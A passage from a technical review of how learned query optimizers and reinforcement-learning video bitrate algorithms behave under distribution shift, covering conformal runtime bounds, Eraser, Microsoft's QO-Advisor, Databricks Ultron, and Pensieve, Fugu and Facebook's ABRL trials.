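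Liu and colleagues tested whether passing the check meant that a plan met the limit. This held for 27 of 30 test queries with a limit of 1,000 ms, and for 29 of 30 with a limit of 2,000 ms. Both results meet the 90% target, but the sample is small. If the true rate were only 80%, it would still hold for 27 or more of 30 queries about one time in eight.

With the limit set at 2,000 ms, the monitor flagged ten queries in the hand-over test. PostgreSQL's plans were faster for seven of them, saving 12,030 ms in total. They were slower than Balsa's for the other three, so the net saving is somewhat below 12,030 ms. Liu and colleagues do not give the time lost on these three. They do report that Balsa's plans for them exceeded the limit, so PostgreSQL's slower plans did too. The fallback therefore makes a very slow plan less likely but does not enforce the limit, because nothing checks PostgreSQL's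 plan.

A flag also does not prove that Balsa's plan was bad. The paper states that a plan that fails the check will break the limit, but its proof covers only plans that pass. Some flagged plans may be good, and a company that sets a stricter limit will discard more of them.

### What the 90% covers

The guarantee holds only on average across queries. Suppose 95% of a company's queries are short lookups and 5% are large reports. Ranges that are right for every lookup and wrong for every report have 95% coverage, which meets a 90% target. The guarantee also doesn't limit how far a running time can fall outside its range, so a plan whose range ends at 240 ms could take 250 ms or an hour. This is a serious weakness for learned planners, whose worst failures tend to be a small number of very slow queries.

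The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 19 independent calibration plans, about one set in twelve gives a range that covers less than 80% of later plans. A larger set reduces this risk, but its size is easy to overstate. Queries in the Join Order Benchmark average eight joins, so 40 calibration queries yield about 320 partial and complete plans. Plans from the same query share tables and probably share errors, so these plans reduce the risk less than 320 independent ones would.

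The runtime monitor's error rate applies to all plans, including those it rejects. Suppose 10% of all plans exceed their predicted time by more than C, and the monitor approves half of all plans. If the approved half includes that entire 10%, then 20% of approved plans could break the limit.

An optimizer that searches for the plan with the lowest predicted running time favours underestimates, so its prediction for the chosen plan is likely to have a worse error than its prediction for a random one. *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions* (2026) argues that earlier conformal methods for optimization cover a point drawn at random, not the decision that the optimizer returns. Liu and colleagues largely avoid this problem because they calibrate on plans that the learned optimizer chose.

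The problem returns when the bounds guide Balsa's search. Balsa then ranks plans by the upper end of their ranges, which favours patterns that it predicts well. With a moderately trained Balsa, this improved 11 of 33 test queries, one of them by a factor of 9.84, and left the others about the same. But the search now picks different plans from those used to calibrate the bounds, so the 90% guarantee no longer applies to them. The method is a promising way to find better plans, but engineers would need to recalibrate on the new plans to get valid ranges.

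### When the workload changes

The 20 places in the example are equally likely only if the calibration scores and the new score are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. New queries can break this assumption, and Liu and colleagues give the example of filters on columns that earlier queries did not use. Growing tables or a busier server can break it too, because the same plan then takes longer.

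The adaptive version widens the range to allow for a shift. It measures the shift by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If this distance between the old and new scores is at most ε, coverage can fall by at most ε. The method therefore aims for coverage of 1 − δ + ε on the old scores, so that at least 1 − δ remains after the shift. With 300 calibration plans, a target of 80% and ε = 0.08, the bound moves from the 241st smallest score to the 265th.

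Liu and colleagues calibrated on the Join Order Benchmark and then tested on other workloads. For Balsa they used the Cardinality Estimation Benchmark, which has large queries built from hand-written templates. For RTOS they used JOBLight-train, a set of synthetic queries over three tables. They first had to modify both optimizers' code, because the published versions could not plan queries from a new workload.

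| | Balsa | RTOS |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated shift | 0.074 | 0.249 |
| Target coverage | 80% | 55% |
| Coverage after the shift, original range | 62% | 20% |
| Coverage after the shift, adaptive range | 80% | 55% |

The adaptive ranges reached their targets, but the target for RTOS was very low, allowing 45% of plans to fall outside the range (δ = 0.45). When ε is at least as large as δ, the method requires 100% coverage of the old scores, which makes the range infinite. RTOS had ε = 0.25, so no finite range could guarantee coverage of 75% or more.

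The estimates of the shift also look too small. A shift of 0.074 can lower coverage by at most 7.4 percentage points, but Balsa's coverage was 18 points below its target. For RTOS, the estimated shift can lower coverage by at most 25 points, but the shortfall was 35. Liu and colleagues used smoothed versions of the two distributions to estimate the distance between them, and smoothing can hide differences. If the true shifts were larger than ε, the guarantee did not apply, and the adaptive ranges reached their targets partly by luck.

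The estimate also requires running times from the new workload, so the adaptive range can help only after enough new queries have run. Until then, queries run without a valid bound.

### Eraser filters out unreliable predictions

*Eraser* (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), developed mostly at Alibaba, sits on top of a learned optimizer and removes candidate plans whose predicted running times it classifies as unreliable. It gives no range or probability. Weng and colleagues assume that the traditional optimizer's plan is always among the candidates.

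Eraser's first stage looks for plans with features absent from the training data, much as a novelty detector triggers a fallback in some video-streaming systems. The features are the types of joins and scans, the links between tables, the filter values, and the shape of the plan. If no training query filtered for films made before 1950, for example, Eraser generates plans with that filter but otherwise familiar features, runs them, and compares the results with the model's predictions. If the predictions are poor, it removes every candidate plan with that filter. Weng and colleagues reason that a model which fails with one unfamiliar feature will probably do worse with several. They generated 200 queries per benchmark for these tests.

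Eraser's second stage uses decision trees, which split plans by one feature at a time, to group the remaining plans. For each group, Eraser computes the ratio of predicted to actual time for past plans. If the model consistently predicted about twice the actual time, Eraser halves the prediction for a new plan in that group, so 600 ms becomes 300 ms. If the ratios vary widely, it removes the plan. For optimizers that compare plans in pairs, such as Lero, Eraser instead ignores comparisons between groups where the model often picked the slower plan.

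Weng and colleagues ran controlled tests on PostgreSQL, measuring regression as the total extra time on queries where the learned optimizer was slower than PostgreSQL's own. With Lero trained on a quarter of the training data for the IMDb film database, the first stage alone removed 68% of the regression, the second alone removed 57%, and the two together removed 96%. The table gives the average time per query for optimizers trained on a quarter of the data. HyperQO is the system that Lehmann and colleagues call HybridQO, and PerfGuard is another optimizer that compares plans in pairs.

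| Optimizer | IMDb, alone | IMDb, with Eraser | STATS, alone | STATS, with Eraser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lero | 7.8 s | 4.2 s | 13.4 s | 12.2 s |
| HyperQO | 5.9 s | 4.1 s | 12.9 s | 11.3 s |
| PerfGuard | 4.7 s | 4.2 s | 19.8 s | 12.2 s |

On TPC-H, Eraser made almost no difference. It added at most 24 ms of planning time per query. Where a learned optimizer had been slower than PostgreSQL, Eraser generally brought it to about PostgreSQL's speed or slightly better. A company therefore gains little speed at that stage, but the optimizer can keep learning from real queries without slowing them down.

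Eraser allows some regressions by design, since the only sure way to remove them all is to return to the traditional optimizer. Engineers set a parameter that weighs speed gains against avoided losses. When Lero had trained on all the IMDb data, Eraser kept every plan that made a query more than twice as slow as with PostgreSQL, because it removes plans in groups and these groups also contained many plans that made queries faster. Keeping these groups improves average performance but leaves the worst slowdowns in place, which is a poor result for anyone who mainly wants to avoid severe slowdowns.

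Growing data may be another gap in Eraser's protection. Its features leave out row counts, so a familiar query still looks familiar after its table doubles in size. Weng and colleagues consider this an advantage, because changes in the data don't disturb the filter. When they started with half of a database and added the rest in stages, Eraser still removed regressions, but they also retrained the learned optimizers after every 100 queries. The test is therefore weak evidence of how Eraser would perform with a model that hasn't been retrained since the data grew, which is the case where Bao's plans ran up to 24 times slower.

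### Bounding regret, and deciding later

Even an accurate bound on running time can miss a silent failure, because a plan that finishes within the bound may still be far slower than another. *Beyond Prediction Residuals* (2026) applies conformal prediction to regret, which is how much worse a decision is than the best one available. The paper covers linear optimization problems, not databases, where finding the best plan for each calibration query would usually take far too long. Engineers could instead run the learned plan and PostgreSQL's plan for each calibration query and use the difference in running time as the score. The result would be a bound on how much slower the learned plan is likely to be than PostgreSQL's, though it would still depend on exchangeability.

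Other work has moved away from query planning or from checking before execution. *ConRAD* (2026) cites Liu and colleagues but applies conformal methods to neural databases, which use neural networks to help answer queries. *LQRS* (2025) describes a system for Spark SQL, an engine that spreads queries over many machines. The system can revise a plan while it runs, using the measured sizes of intermediate results, whereas a check before execution has to rely on predicted sizes.

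In controlled tests, the learned optimizer Lero took nearly six times as long as Spark SQL's built-in optimizer on the Join Order Benchmark (33,212 seconds in total against 5,821), but only about a third as long on STACK (4,232 seconds against 13,149). LQRS took 3,070 seconds on the Join Order Benchmark and was the fastest system on all four benchmarks in the study. The paper reports that LQRS produced no inferior plans for the test queries. However, LQRS does not bound the running time in advance, so a user with a strict deadline would still need a separate time limit.

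## Microsoft's steered query optimizer in production

A company that runs the same queries every day can try a new query plan on spare machines before any user depends on it. Microsoft does this with QO-Advisor, which adjusts the optimizer of SCOPE, its engine for very large data jobs. In *Deploying a Steered Query Optimizer in Production at Microsoft*, Zhang, Interlandi and colleagues (2022) report that Microsoft turned QO-Advisor on by default for a SCOPE workload in November 2021, and they believe it was the first system of its kind in production. A contextual bandit suggests adjustments and a supervised model decides which to accept, so QO-Advisor is not a full reinforcement-learning agent.

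### Jobs that come back

SCOPE runs hundreds of thousands of jobs a day. More than 60% of them recur, meaning the same script runs again with new data and new filter values. A typical one totals sales by region every night. Last night's run is a good predictor of tonight's, provided the data hasn't changed much.

The SCOPE optimizer builds a plan by applying rules, such as one that turns a join into a particular kind of join. It has 256 rules, most of which engineers can switch on or off. Users already do this by hand, on some days for up to 9% of jobs. Bao's experiments used 48 hint sets, but 256 switches have 2²⁵⁶ possible settings, far too many to list.

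Most rules don't affect a given job. QO-Advisor finds the ones that do by switching off the rules the optimizer used, recompiling the job, and noting which other rules take their place. It repeats this until no new rules appear. The resulting set, called the job's span, averages about ten rules.

### Why the learning happens offline

Negi, Interlandi and colleagues (2021), in *Steering Query Optimizers*, had already adapted Bao's approach to SCOPE and found average savings of 7–30% in latency, the time from a job's start to its end. Their method compiled each job under 1,000 random rule settings, ran the ten most promising, and kept the best. Repeating this for every recurring job took a lot of computation. When a setting with many changed rules slowed a job down, engineers had little hope of finding out why.

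Bao avoids the random search, but it must run some bad plans to learn that they are bad. At SCOPE's size, a plan that takes a hundred times too long wastes a lot of computing. Zhang and colleagues add that experiments on critical customer jobs are difficult and sometimes forbidden. They therefore moved the learning into a separate pipeline that runs once a day on logs a few days old. The live optimizer only checks whether the pipeline has produced a hint for the job.

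### One suggestion, from choice to release

Suppose the nightly sales job has ten rules in its span. The bandit can flip one of them or leave them all alone, so it has 11 options instead of 1,024 possible combinations. If the job later slows down, engineers know which change to undo. A single flip can still do great harm. When Zhang and colleagues flipped random rules and ignored the optimizer's cost estimates, some jobs became slower by orders of magnitude.

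The bandit chooses a flip based on the span, the input size and a few other facts about the job. Its reward is the old estimated cost divided by the new one, so a flip that cuts the estimate from 1,000 to 800 earns 1.25. To learn, it also tries random flips, compiling the jobs without running them so that a bad flip wastes only compilation time. Zhang and colleagues clip extreme rewards to keep a few odd jobs from dominating the training. As with JoinGym's cap on join costs, the clipped reward hardly distinguishes a bad plan from a disastrous one.

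Next, SCOPE compiles the job with the suggested flip. This catches flips that prevent the job from compiling and flips that the optimizer predicts will be harmful. The table shows the results for 3,552 jobs from one day, with random flips for comparison.

| Result of compiling again | Random flip | Bandit's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Lower estimated cost | 377 (10.6%) | 1,226 (34.5%) |
| Same estimated cost | 1,257 (35.4%) | 1,141 (32.1%) |
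| Higher estimated cost | 1,280 (36.0%) | 693 (19.5%) |
| Compilation failed | 638 (18.0%) | 492 (13.9%) |

The bandit found a lower cost about three times as often as chance. Even so, a third of its choices raised the estimate or broke the job, and the pipeline stopped 2,326 of the 3,552 at this point. (Some of the 1,141 with the same cost may be jobs that the bandit chose to leave alone.)

A lower estimated cost doesn't necessarily make a job faster. In a test of 950 jobs, more than 40% of those with large estimated savings ran slower. QO-Advisor therefore runs the remaining jobs in a test environment, with and without the flip. These trials are the most resource-intensive part of the pipeline, so it tests one randomly chosen job per script, starts with the jobs that have the lowest estimated costs, and stops when the budget runs out. A trial can take up to 24 hours.

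A single trial can mislead because SCOPE's machines are shared and their load varies. Zhang and colleagues ran the same unchanged jobs ten times, and the latency of more than 90% of them varied by more than 5%. A useless flip looks like an improvement if it happens to be tried when load is low, and a pipeline that keeps every apparent improvement will keep many such flips. When the researchers repeated successful trials a week later, more than 40% of the jobs ran slower than with the default rules.

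The validation model is meant to catch these accidents. It is a linear regression that uses the change in how much data a job reads and writes to predict the change in machine time, which is the total processor and input/output time across all machines. The amount of data depends much less on how busy the machines are. A flip passes if the model predicts a saving of at least 10%. In a test on 150 jobs from a later date than the training data, 85% of the flips that passed saved at least 10%, and 91% saved something.

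Zhang and colleagues don't report how many flips fail validation, but their other figures allow a rough estimate of how many suggestions are dropped after compilation. About 66% of jobs have at least one rule in their span, and 34.5% of those, or 23% of all jobs, get a lower estimated cost. Only about 5% of jobs end up with a hint. The later stages therefore seem to remove nearly four in five of the remaining suggestions, though some of these were never tried because the budget ran out.

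The pipeline writes a file of scripts and hints for the flips that pass. A separate service checks the file's format, records its version and loads it into the optimizer, which applies the flip whenever the sales script runs again. Engineers can reverse the flip by removing one hint, but they first have to notice the problem. The paper lists automatic detection of regressions after release as future work. Microsoft's SOL, a framework for learning agents on cloud servers, instead runs its checks alongside the agent while it operates.

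### The regressions that remained

The main results come from 70 production jobs that matched QO-Advisor's hints on one day. Microsoft ran these jobs in the test environment before launch, so the results come from a controlled test on real software. Zhang and colleagues give no figures for what users experienced after launch.

| | Total over 70 jobs | Best job | Worst job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine time | −14.3% | about −50% | +15% |
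| Latency | −8.9% | about −90% | about +45% |
| Containers used | −52.8% | more than −60% | about +10% |

The worst increase in machine time was 100% in the earlier work, which used random flips and no validation, so the pipeline clearly reduced the largest increases. It was less effective at limiting latency, which rose for about 20% of the jobs. The validation model checks machine time, and a job can use fewer machines and still take longer. With the worst latency increase, 45%, a two-hour job would take almost three hours and still count as a success if its machine time fell.

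Zhang and colleagues write that if even 1% of SCOPE jobs regressed, complaints could overwhelm the product team. If 5% of jobs get hints and 20% of those become slower, that is 1% of all jobs. The comparison is a little unfair, since many of the slowdowns were probably small and some were noise, but it suggests that Microsoft launched with a thinner margin than the averages imply.

The test also provides little evidence about distribution shift, because its 70 jobs come from a single day, soon after the pipeline produced the hints. *Low Rank Learning for Offline Query Optimization* (2025) describes the approach of QO-Advisor and a similar system, AutoSteer, as ensuring that no query ever regresses "absent data shift". Even with that exception, the claim is stronger than QO-Advisor's own results, in which a fifth of the jobs slowed down. The exception matters a lot for recurring jobs. If the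 trial of the sales job used an ordinary Tuesday's data, it gives no assurance about the first night of the holiday season, when the input might be ten times as large. Daily runs of the pipeline help with gradual growth but not with a sudden jump.

### Training the bandit to avoid bad surprises

The original bandit tries to maximize average reward, which can improve even when a few jobs get much slower. *Conditionally Risk-Averse Contextual Bandits* (Farsang, Mineiro and Zhang, 2022) changes what the bandit predicts so that a chance of a large loss counts for more.

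Suppose the sales job takes 10 minutes with the default rules. Flip A always cuts it to 9 minutes. Flip B cuts it to 8 minutes on nine nights out of ten but raises it to 16 on the tenth. Flip B has the better average, 8.8 minutes, so an ordinary bandit selects it.

An ordinary bandit learns averages because it trains its predictions with squared error, which penalises guesses that are too high and too low equally. Expectile loss penalises them differently. For a predicted time p and an actual time v, the loss is

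(1 − q)(v − p)² if the job took longer than predicted, and q(p − v)² if it took less.

With q = 0.5 the two penalties are equal and the best prediction is the average. With q = 0.2, an underestimate costs four times as much as an overestimate of the same size, so the best prediction moves up. For flip B, it is the p at which the weighted errors on the two sides balance:

0.8 × 0.1 × (16 − p) = 0.2 × 0.9 × (p − 8), which gives p ≈ 10.5.

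Flip A's time never varies, so its prediction stays at 9 minutes. The bandit now ranks flip A first and flip B below leaving the rules alone.

Other measures of risk, including the widely used average of the worst few percent of outcomes, would also penalise flip B. Farsang and colleagues chose the expectile because a model can learn it by minimising a loss one example at a time, as it would learn an average, and because the loss has the mathematical shape that their proof needs. They also calculate risk separately for each job, so a gain for one customer can't offset a risk taken with another's job. This is appropriate when each customer has been promised a certain level of service.

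The proof bounds how much extra risk the bandit takes on over time, including the risk from its experiments, compared with always choosing the least risky option for each job. The bound holds even if an adversary picks the order of the jobs, but it doesn't cover every kind of shift, because it assumes that the bandit's family of models includes one that gives the right risk for every job throughout. If a table grows and nothing in the bandit's input reflects it, the same input now carries a different risk, and the assumption fails. The bandit also can't learn about slow nights until its training data includes them. If flip B's 16-minute runs happen only at the end of the year, a bandit trained in spring will predict 8 minutes for any q.

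Farsang and colleagues tested the method on data from SCOPE, but not on live jobs. They measured how each query performed under several rule settings, typically three, then built a simulator that returned only the result for the setting the bandit chose. Moving from q = 0.5 to q = 0.2 cut the average size of the regressions by more than half and kept almost all of the average speed-up. That is a good trade, but the regression figure is an average over the queries that slowed down, so it doesn't show the worst case or how many queries slowed down.

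Caution reduced performance more in the other simulations. When the bandit set prices for houses in King County, Washington, q = 0.2 cut the share of failed sales from about 18% to 9% but reduced average profit by about 6%. Extreme caution can also be counterproductive, because the bandit needs far more data when q is very small. On the SCOPE data, every setting below 0.0001 did worse on both speed-up and regressions than some less cautious setting.

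### Other operators, and what they say about shift

Tian still lists QO-Advisor among Microsoft's learned optimization methods but gives no newer measurements. The bandit ran on Personalizer, a cloud service that Microsoft scheduled for retirement on 1 October 2026, according to its *Personalizer documentation*. The retirement need not end QO-Advisor, since its first prototype used an open-source bandit library instead.

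The most detailed recent results from live use come from Databricks, which sells a cloud data platform. *Ultron* (Nakandala, Korlapati and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that records what happened when a query ran and uses the record the next time. It is mainly used to choose between two ways of joining tables spread over many machines. Copying one table to every machine is fast if that table is small but can crash machines if it is large. Splitting both tables is slower but safer, so the Databricks optimizer does that when the table sizes are uncertain. Ultron switches to copying if its record shows that one table was small last time.

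Nakandala and colleagues decided against using reinforcement learning, including bandits, in Ultron because RL has to experiment, and customers of a live system would notice their queries being fast one day and slow the next. QO-Advisor can use a bandit because its experiments happen in the compiler. Ultron tries a plan only when there is evidence that it will help, so it gives up some possible gains.

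For two weeks, Databricks randomly assigned customer queries to run with or without Ultron, then compared pairs of runs. With Ultron, 86% of eligible queries ran faster, and the median query improved by 25%. The other 14% ran slower, and the worst took 2.5 times as long. Other work on the same machines affected these times, so some of the gains and losses are noise. Still, these results come from production, and the QO-Advisor paper lacks such evidence. When a customer complains, the main remedy is to turn Ultron off for that query or that group of machines.

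Ultron also checks explicitly for data growth. It stores each record under a number S, which is the sum of the base-2 logarithms of the sizes of the tables read, rounded up. When one table doubles, S rises by 1. Ultron looks first for a record with the current S and then for one with S one higher or lower, so it still uses the old record after a single doubling. If two tables in a query both double, S rises by 2, the old record no longer matches, and the query gets its default plan. This check would have caught many of the queries in Lehmann and colleagues' test, where Bao kept using its model after the database doubled. It misses changes that don't affect table sizes, such as one customer suddenly accounting for most of the orders. Nakandala and colleagues argue, based partly on earlier studies, that such changes rarely alter the best plan in an established database.

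Google's BigQuery relies more on checking after release. *Agentic Future Ready With BigQuery* (Yong and Goel, 2026) reports that BigQuery measures the result when it applies an optimization learned from past runs. If the query doesn't improve significantly, BigQuery withdraws the optimization and never tries it again for that query. This provides the automatic reversal that QO-Advisor lacked in 2022, but a user has at least one slow run before it happens. The main evidence is one unnamed customer, whose 90th-percentile running time fell by up to 50% with no regressions. Yong and Goel are product managers writing on the company's marketing blog, and one satisfied customer's results are weak evidence of how often the system goes wrong. For updates to BigQuery itself, Google Cloud's *How BigQuery uses replay testing* describes a check closer to Microsoft's trial runs. Google re-runs a sample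 of customers' past queries and holds the update back if it finds regressions.

None of these accounts describes a specific failure that its operator traced to distribution shift. Tian mentions the risk from changing workloads but reports no incident. Nakandala and colleagues warn that old records can lead to wrong decisions, and they attribute some of Ultron's regressions to tables with very uneven data, but they don't break down the 14% by cause. Such failures may still happen, because operators choose what to publish. Operators can also miss them, since, as Nakandala and colleagues point out, a live query runs with only one kind of join.

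## Video streaming: choosing bitrates on unfamiliar networks

A video service can assign algorithms to viewers at random and compare the results, as Databricks did with its customers' queries. Researchers have tested policies trained with reinforcement learning this way on a public television website and on Facebook. Others have used emulated networks to test monitors that detect unfamiliar conditions and switch to a simple rule for choosing bitrates.

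### The bitrate decision

A streaming service splits each video into chunks of a few seconds and stores every chunk at several bitrates. A higher bitrate gives a sharper picture but a larger file. The player downloads chunks one at a time into a buffer and plays them from there. If the buffer empties, the video stalls until the next chunk arrives.

An adaptive bitrate algorithm picks the bitrate of each chunk of video before the player downloads it. Suppose the player has 6 seconds of video in its buffer, the network delivers 2 megabits per second (Mbps), and each chunk lasts 4 seconds. At 4.3 Mbps, the next chunk contains 17.2 megabits and takes 8.6 seconds to arrive, so the video stalls for 2.6 seconds. At 1.85 Mbps, the chunk takes 3.7 seconds to arrive and the video keeps playing.

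Mao, Netravali and Alizadeh (2017), in *Neural Adaptive Video Streaming with Pensieve*, score a video with a standard formula for quality of experience (QoE):

QoE = Σ q(Rₙ) − μ Σ Tₙ − Σ |q(Rₙ₊₁) − q(Rₙ)|

Rₙ is the bitrate of chunk n, q converts a bitrate into perceived quality, and Tₙ is the number of seconds the video stalls while chunk n downloads. The last term penalises changes in quality from one chunk to the next. In the simplest version, q(R) is just the bitrate in Mbps and μ is 4.3, so one second of stalling cancels the quality score of a chunk at the top bitrate. If the previous chunk in the example was at 1.85 Mbps, choosing 4.3 Mbps scores 4.3 − 4.3 × 2.6 − 2.45 = −9.3, while staying at 1.85 Mbps scores 1.85.

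Other versions of q reward increases at high bitrates less, or reward high definition much more, so two services could rank the same algorithms differently. In every version, each bitrate choice affects later ones, because a large chunk drains the buffer and leaves less protection if the network slows down. Researchers therefore treat the problem as one for reinforcement learning.

### Pensieve and the buffer-based rule

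Mao and colleagues built Pensieve, a full reinforcement-learning agent. Its state includes the download time and throughput (the data rate the network achieved) for each of the last eight chunks. It also includes the size of the next chunk at every bitrate, the buffer level, the last bitrate and the number of chunks left. A neural network turns this state into a probability for each bitrate. The reward is each chunk's contribution to the QoE score. During training, a second network estimates the value function, and the algorithm makes a choice more likely if it led to a higher total reward than that estimate.

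Pensieve trains in a simulator that replays traces, which are recordings of a network's throughput over time. The simulator computes each chunk's download time from its size and the trace, and simulates 100 hours of video in 10 minutes. It assumes that every download uses all the recorded throughput. Real downloads often don't, because a connection that has been idle may restart slowly, and small chunks then finish before it reaches full speed. Mao and colleagues confirmed this effect on an emulated 6 Mbps link and avoided it by changing a server setting. They accepted that no simulator is exact, but argued that Pensieve could still learn good policies by training on a large enough variety of networks.

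Mao and colleagues used network traces from American broadband connections and from mobile devices on Norwegian buses and trains. They kept only traces with an average throughput below 6 Mbps and a minimum above 0.2 Mbps, because choosing a bitrate is trivial on very fast or very slow networks. On the test traces, Pensieve's average quality of experience (QoE) was 12–25% higher than that of the best existing algorithm. An agent trained only on synthetic networks also beat the existing algorithms on both kinds of real trace, which Mao and colleagues took as evidence that Pensieve generalises well.

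The buffer-based rule, one of the existing algorithms, ignores throughput. One version tries to keep at least 5 seconds of video in the buffer and picks the highest bitrate once the buffer holds more than 15 seconds. In between, it raises the bitrate as the buffer fills. The rule isn't trained, so there is no training data for a new network to differ from. When the network slows for any reason, the buffer drains and the rule lowers the bitrate. A sudden drop in throughput can still stall the video. If throughput falls to 0.5 Mbps just after the player requests a 4.3 Mbps chunk with 15 seconds in the buffer, the download takes 34 seconds and the video stalls for 19 seconds.

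### Pensieve on real viewers

Puffer is a research website at Stanford that streams live television to the public for free. Yan, Ayers and colleagues (2020), in *Learning in situ*, used it for a trial of five bitrate algorithms. The website assigned each visit to one of them at random, and viewers did not know which. The main trial ran for about eight months of 2019 and covered 637,189 streams to 54,612 internet addresses, or 13.1 years of video.

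Besides Pensieve and the buffer-based rule, the trial included three algorithms that predict how fast the next chunks will arrive and plan bitrates several chunks ahead. MPC-HM predicts from the throughput of the last five chunks, RobustMPC-HM does the same more cautiously, and Fugu predicts with a neural network. The table gives picture quality as SSIM, a measure of how closely the compressed picture matches the original.

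| Algorithm | Time stalled | Picture quality | Variation in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fugu | 0.13% | 16.64 dB | 0.74 dB |
| MPC-HM | 0.22% | 16.61 dB | 0.79 dB |
| Buffer-based rule | 0.19% | 16.56 dB | 1.11 dB |
| Pensieve | 0.17% | 16.26 dB | 1.05 dB |
| RobustMPC-HM | 0.12% | 16.01 dB | 0.98 dB |

Pensieve stalled for about 6.1 seconds per hour, compared with 6.8 for the simple buffer-based rule, but Pensieve's picture quality was lower. Yan and colleagues conclude that Pensieve did not outperform the rule.

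The difference in stalls may be due to chance. Although each algorithm streamed at least 2.5 years of video, the 95% confidence interval on its stall rate was between ±13% and ±21% of the rate itself. Even with the narrowest interval, the buffer-based rule's stall rate could be anywhere from about 0.165% to 0.215%, a range that includes Pensieve's 0.17%. The intervals are wide because only 4% of streams stalled and viewing times vary enormously. Yan and colleagues calculate that a year of video per algorithm is too little to detect a 20% improvement in stalls. Earlier papers had claimed gains of this size from traces or from live tests lasting hours or days.

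The same noise can hide a silent failure. If a new version of an algorithm stalls 15% more often, no viewer sees anything worse than an ordinary stall, and a small service may need years of viewing data to detect the increase.

An average over all viewers also hides differences between networks. The preprint of the study, *Learning in situ* by Yan, Ayers and colleagues (2019), reports interim results for connections averaging less than 6 Mbps, which made up 16% of viewing time but 82% of stalled time. On these connections, Pensieve stalled less than the buffer-based rule but delivered considerably worse picture quality. Pensieve's training traces also averaged less than 6 Mbps, so these viewers' networks were probably the most similar to those it was trained on.

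The comparison wasn't entirely fair to Pensieve. Yan and colleagues followed its creators' advice, trained six versions and picked the best, but they couldn't make it optimise SSIM. It optimised for a high bitrate instead, while the other four algorithms had the SSIM of every version of every chunk. This difference probably explains part of the gap in picture quality, but not all of it, because the buffer-based rule also delivered a higher average bitrate than Pensieve in the interim data. Yan and colleagues add that Pensieve may still be useful where a service plays similar, pre-recorded videos over familiar networks.

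### Training on data from the service itself

If unrepresentative traces were the whole problem, new traces should solve it. Yan and colleagues retrained one algorithm on throughput traces from Puffer instead of its original traces, tested it on Puffer again, and got similar results. (Of the five algorithms in the main trial, only Pensieve learned from such traces.)

A trace records the throughput that one sequence of downloads achieved. If the agent had requested larger or smaller chunks, the throughput would have been different, and the trace doesn't show by how much. So even a simulator that replays traces from the right network can respond wrongly to the agent's choices.

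Fugu avoids this problem by learning only part of the task. Its neural network is trained with supervised learning, not reinforcement learning, to predict how long a chunk of a given size will take to arrive. A conventional planner uses these predictions to choose bitrates for the next five chunks. Each real download reveals the true time within seconds, so ordinary viewing produces correct training examples. Fugu was the only algorithm in the table with both fewer stalls and better picture quality than the buffer-based rule.

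The source of the training data made a large difference. In early 2019, Yan and colleagues also gave some Puffer viewers a version of Fugu with the same design that had trained in a network emulator, using the American broadband traces. It performed far worse than every other algorithm. The design mattered too. When Fugu's network predicted a single time instead of a range of times with probabilities, viewers spent three to nine times as much time stalled.

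Yan and colleagues normally retrain Fugu every day on the last 14 days of data. To test whether this helps, they compared the daily version in August 2019 with versions frozen in February, March, April and May. They found no significant difference, but each version streamed only 106 to 131 days of video, so the test could have detected only a large one. The result does suggest that conditions on Puffer did not change drastically over six months. They warn that a viewer on an unfamiliar network could still send Fugu "into a tailspin" before its next retraining.

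An RL agent could in principle also train on live viewers, which would make its experience as real as Fugu's. But it learns by varying its choices slightly and observing whether the reward changes. In the preprint, Yan and colleagues estimate that distinguishing two algorithms whose true performance differs by 15% takes about two years of video. Training involves many such comparisons, so training on live viewers would be extremely slow or need a very large service.

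### Facebook's production trial

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2019) describe ABRL, a successor to Pensieve for videos on Facebook's website, in *Real-world Video Adaptation with Reinforcement Learning*. They trained it in a simulator on more than 100,000 traces from Facebook's own viewers, then compared it with the company's hand-written algorithm in a week-long test covering more than 30 million viewing sessions.

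ABRL raised the average bitrate by 1.6%, a gain that was statistically significant on every day of the week. It also cut stalls by 0.4%, which Yan and colleagues regard as noise. On connections slower than 0.5 Mbps, it raised the bitrate by 5.9% and cut stalls by 2.4%. A 1.6% gain is worth having at Facebook's size, but it is far below the 12–25% gains in Pensieve's experiments. Mao and colleagues attribute the difference mostly to the audience, since people who watch on the website tend to have well-connected desktops or laptops.

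The trial had two main safeguards. The first was the choice of the agent's reward function. ABRL's designers wanted a higher bitrate without more stalls but did not know which reward weights would achieve that. They therefore trained agents with many different weights and searched for weights that raised video quality while making stalls at most 5% worse than with the existing algorithm. For the live trial, they chose from the policies with the largest reductions in stalls. They did all of this in the simulator, before involving any viewers.

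The second safeguard was to replace the neural network. Mao and colleagues noticed that its decisions were close to linear, so they fitted a formula to them:

target = a × predicted bandwidth + b × buffer level + c

The player picks the highest available bitrate below the target. An engineer has only three numbers to examine, and can confirm that a fuller buffer never lowers the bitrate by checking that b is positive. It is also easy to work out in advance how the formula behaves on unusual inputs. Proving a similar property of a neural network requires formal verification, which researchers have since applied to Pensieve.

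The readable formula performed somewhat worse than the network, especially in the tail. In simulation, its average stall rate was 0.8% higher than the network's, and its 95th-percentile stall rate was 8.9% higher. A linear policy trained directly did worse than the existing algorithm.

Facebook's viewers therefore used a simple rule derived from a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, not the network itself. The trial is good evidence that reinforcement learning can help engineers find a better rule, but weak evidence about distribution shift, because the training traces came from the same website. ABRL also trained only once, and the week-long trial was too short to show how the rule's performance would change over time.

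### Where Pensieve did worse than random choice

To create severe shifts, Rotman and colleagues trained Pensieve on each of six datasets of network throughput and tested it on all six, which gives 6 matched pairs and 30 mismatched ones. Two datasets were real (3G in Norway and 4G in Belgium). They generated the other four by drawing each throughput value independently from a probability distribution. Two of these used gamma distributions, one a logistic distribution and one an exponential distribution. The controlled tests used real video software on an emulated network, without live viewers.

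Pensieve beat the buffer-based rule on all six matched pairs. On the mismatched pairs it was usually worse than the rule, and sometimes much worse than choosing every bitrate at random. To compare results across datasets, Rotman and colleagues put them on a common scale:

score = (Pensieve's QoE − random QoE) / (buffer-based QoE − random QoE)

A score of 1 matches the performance of the buffer-based rule, and 0 matches that of random choice. For example, if random choice earns −100, the rule earns 50, and Pensieve earns −250, Pensieve's score is −1. Some of the actual scores were so low that the charts need a logarithmic scale.

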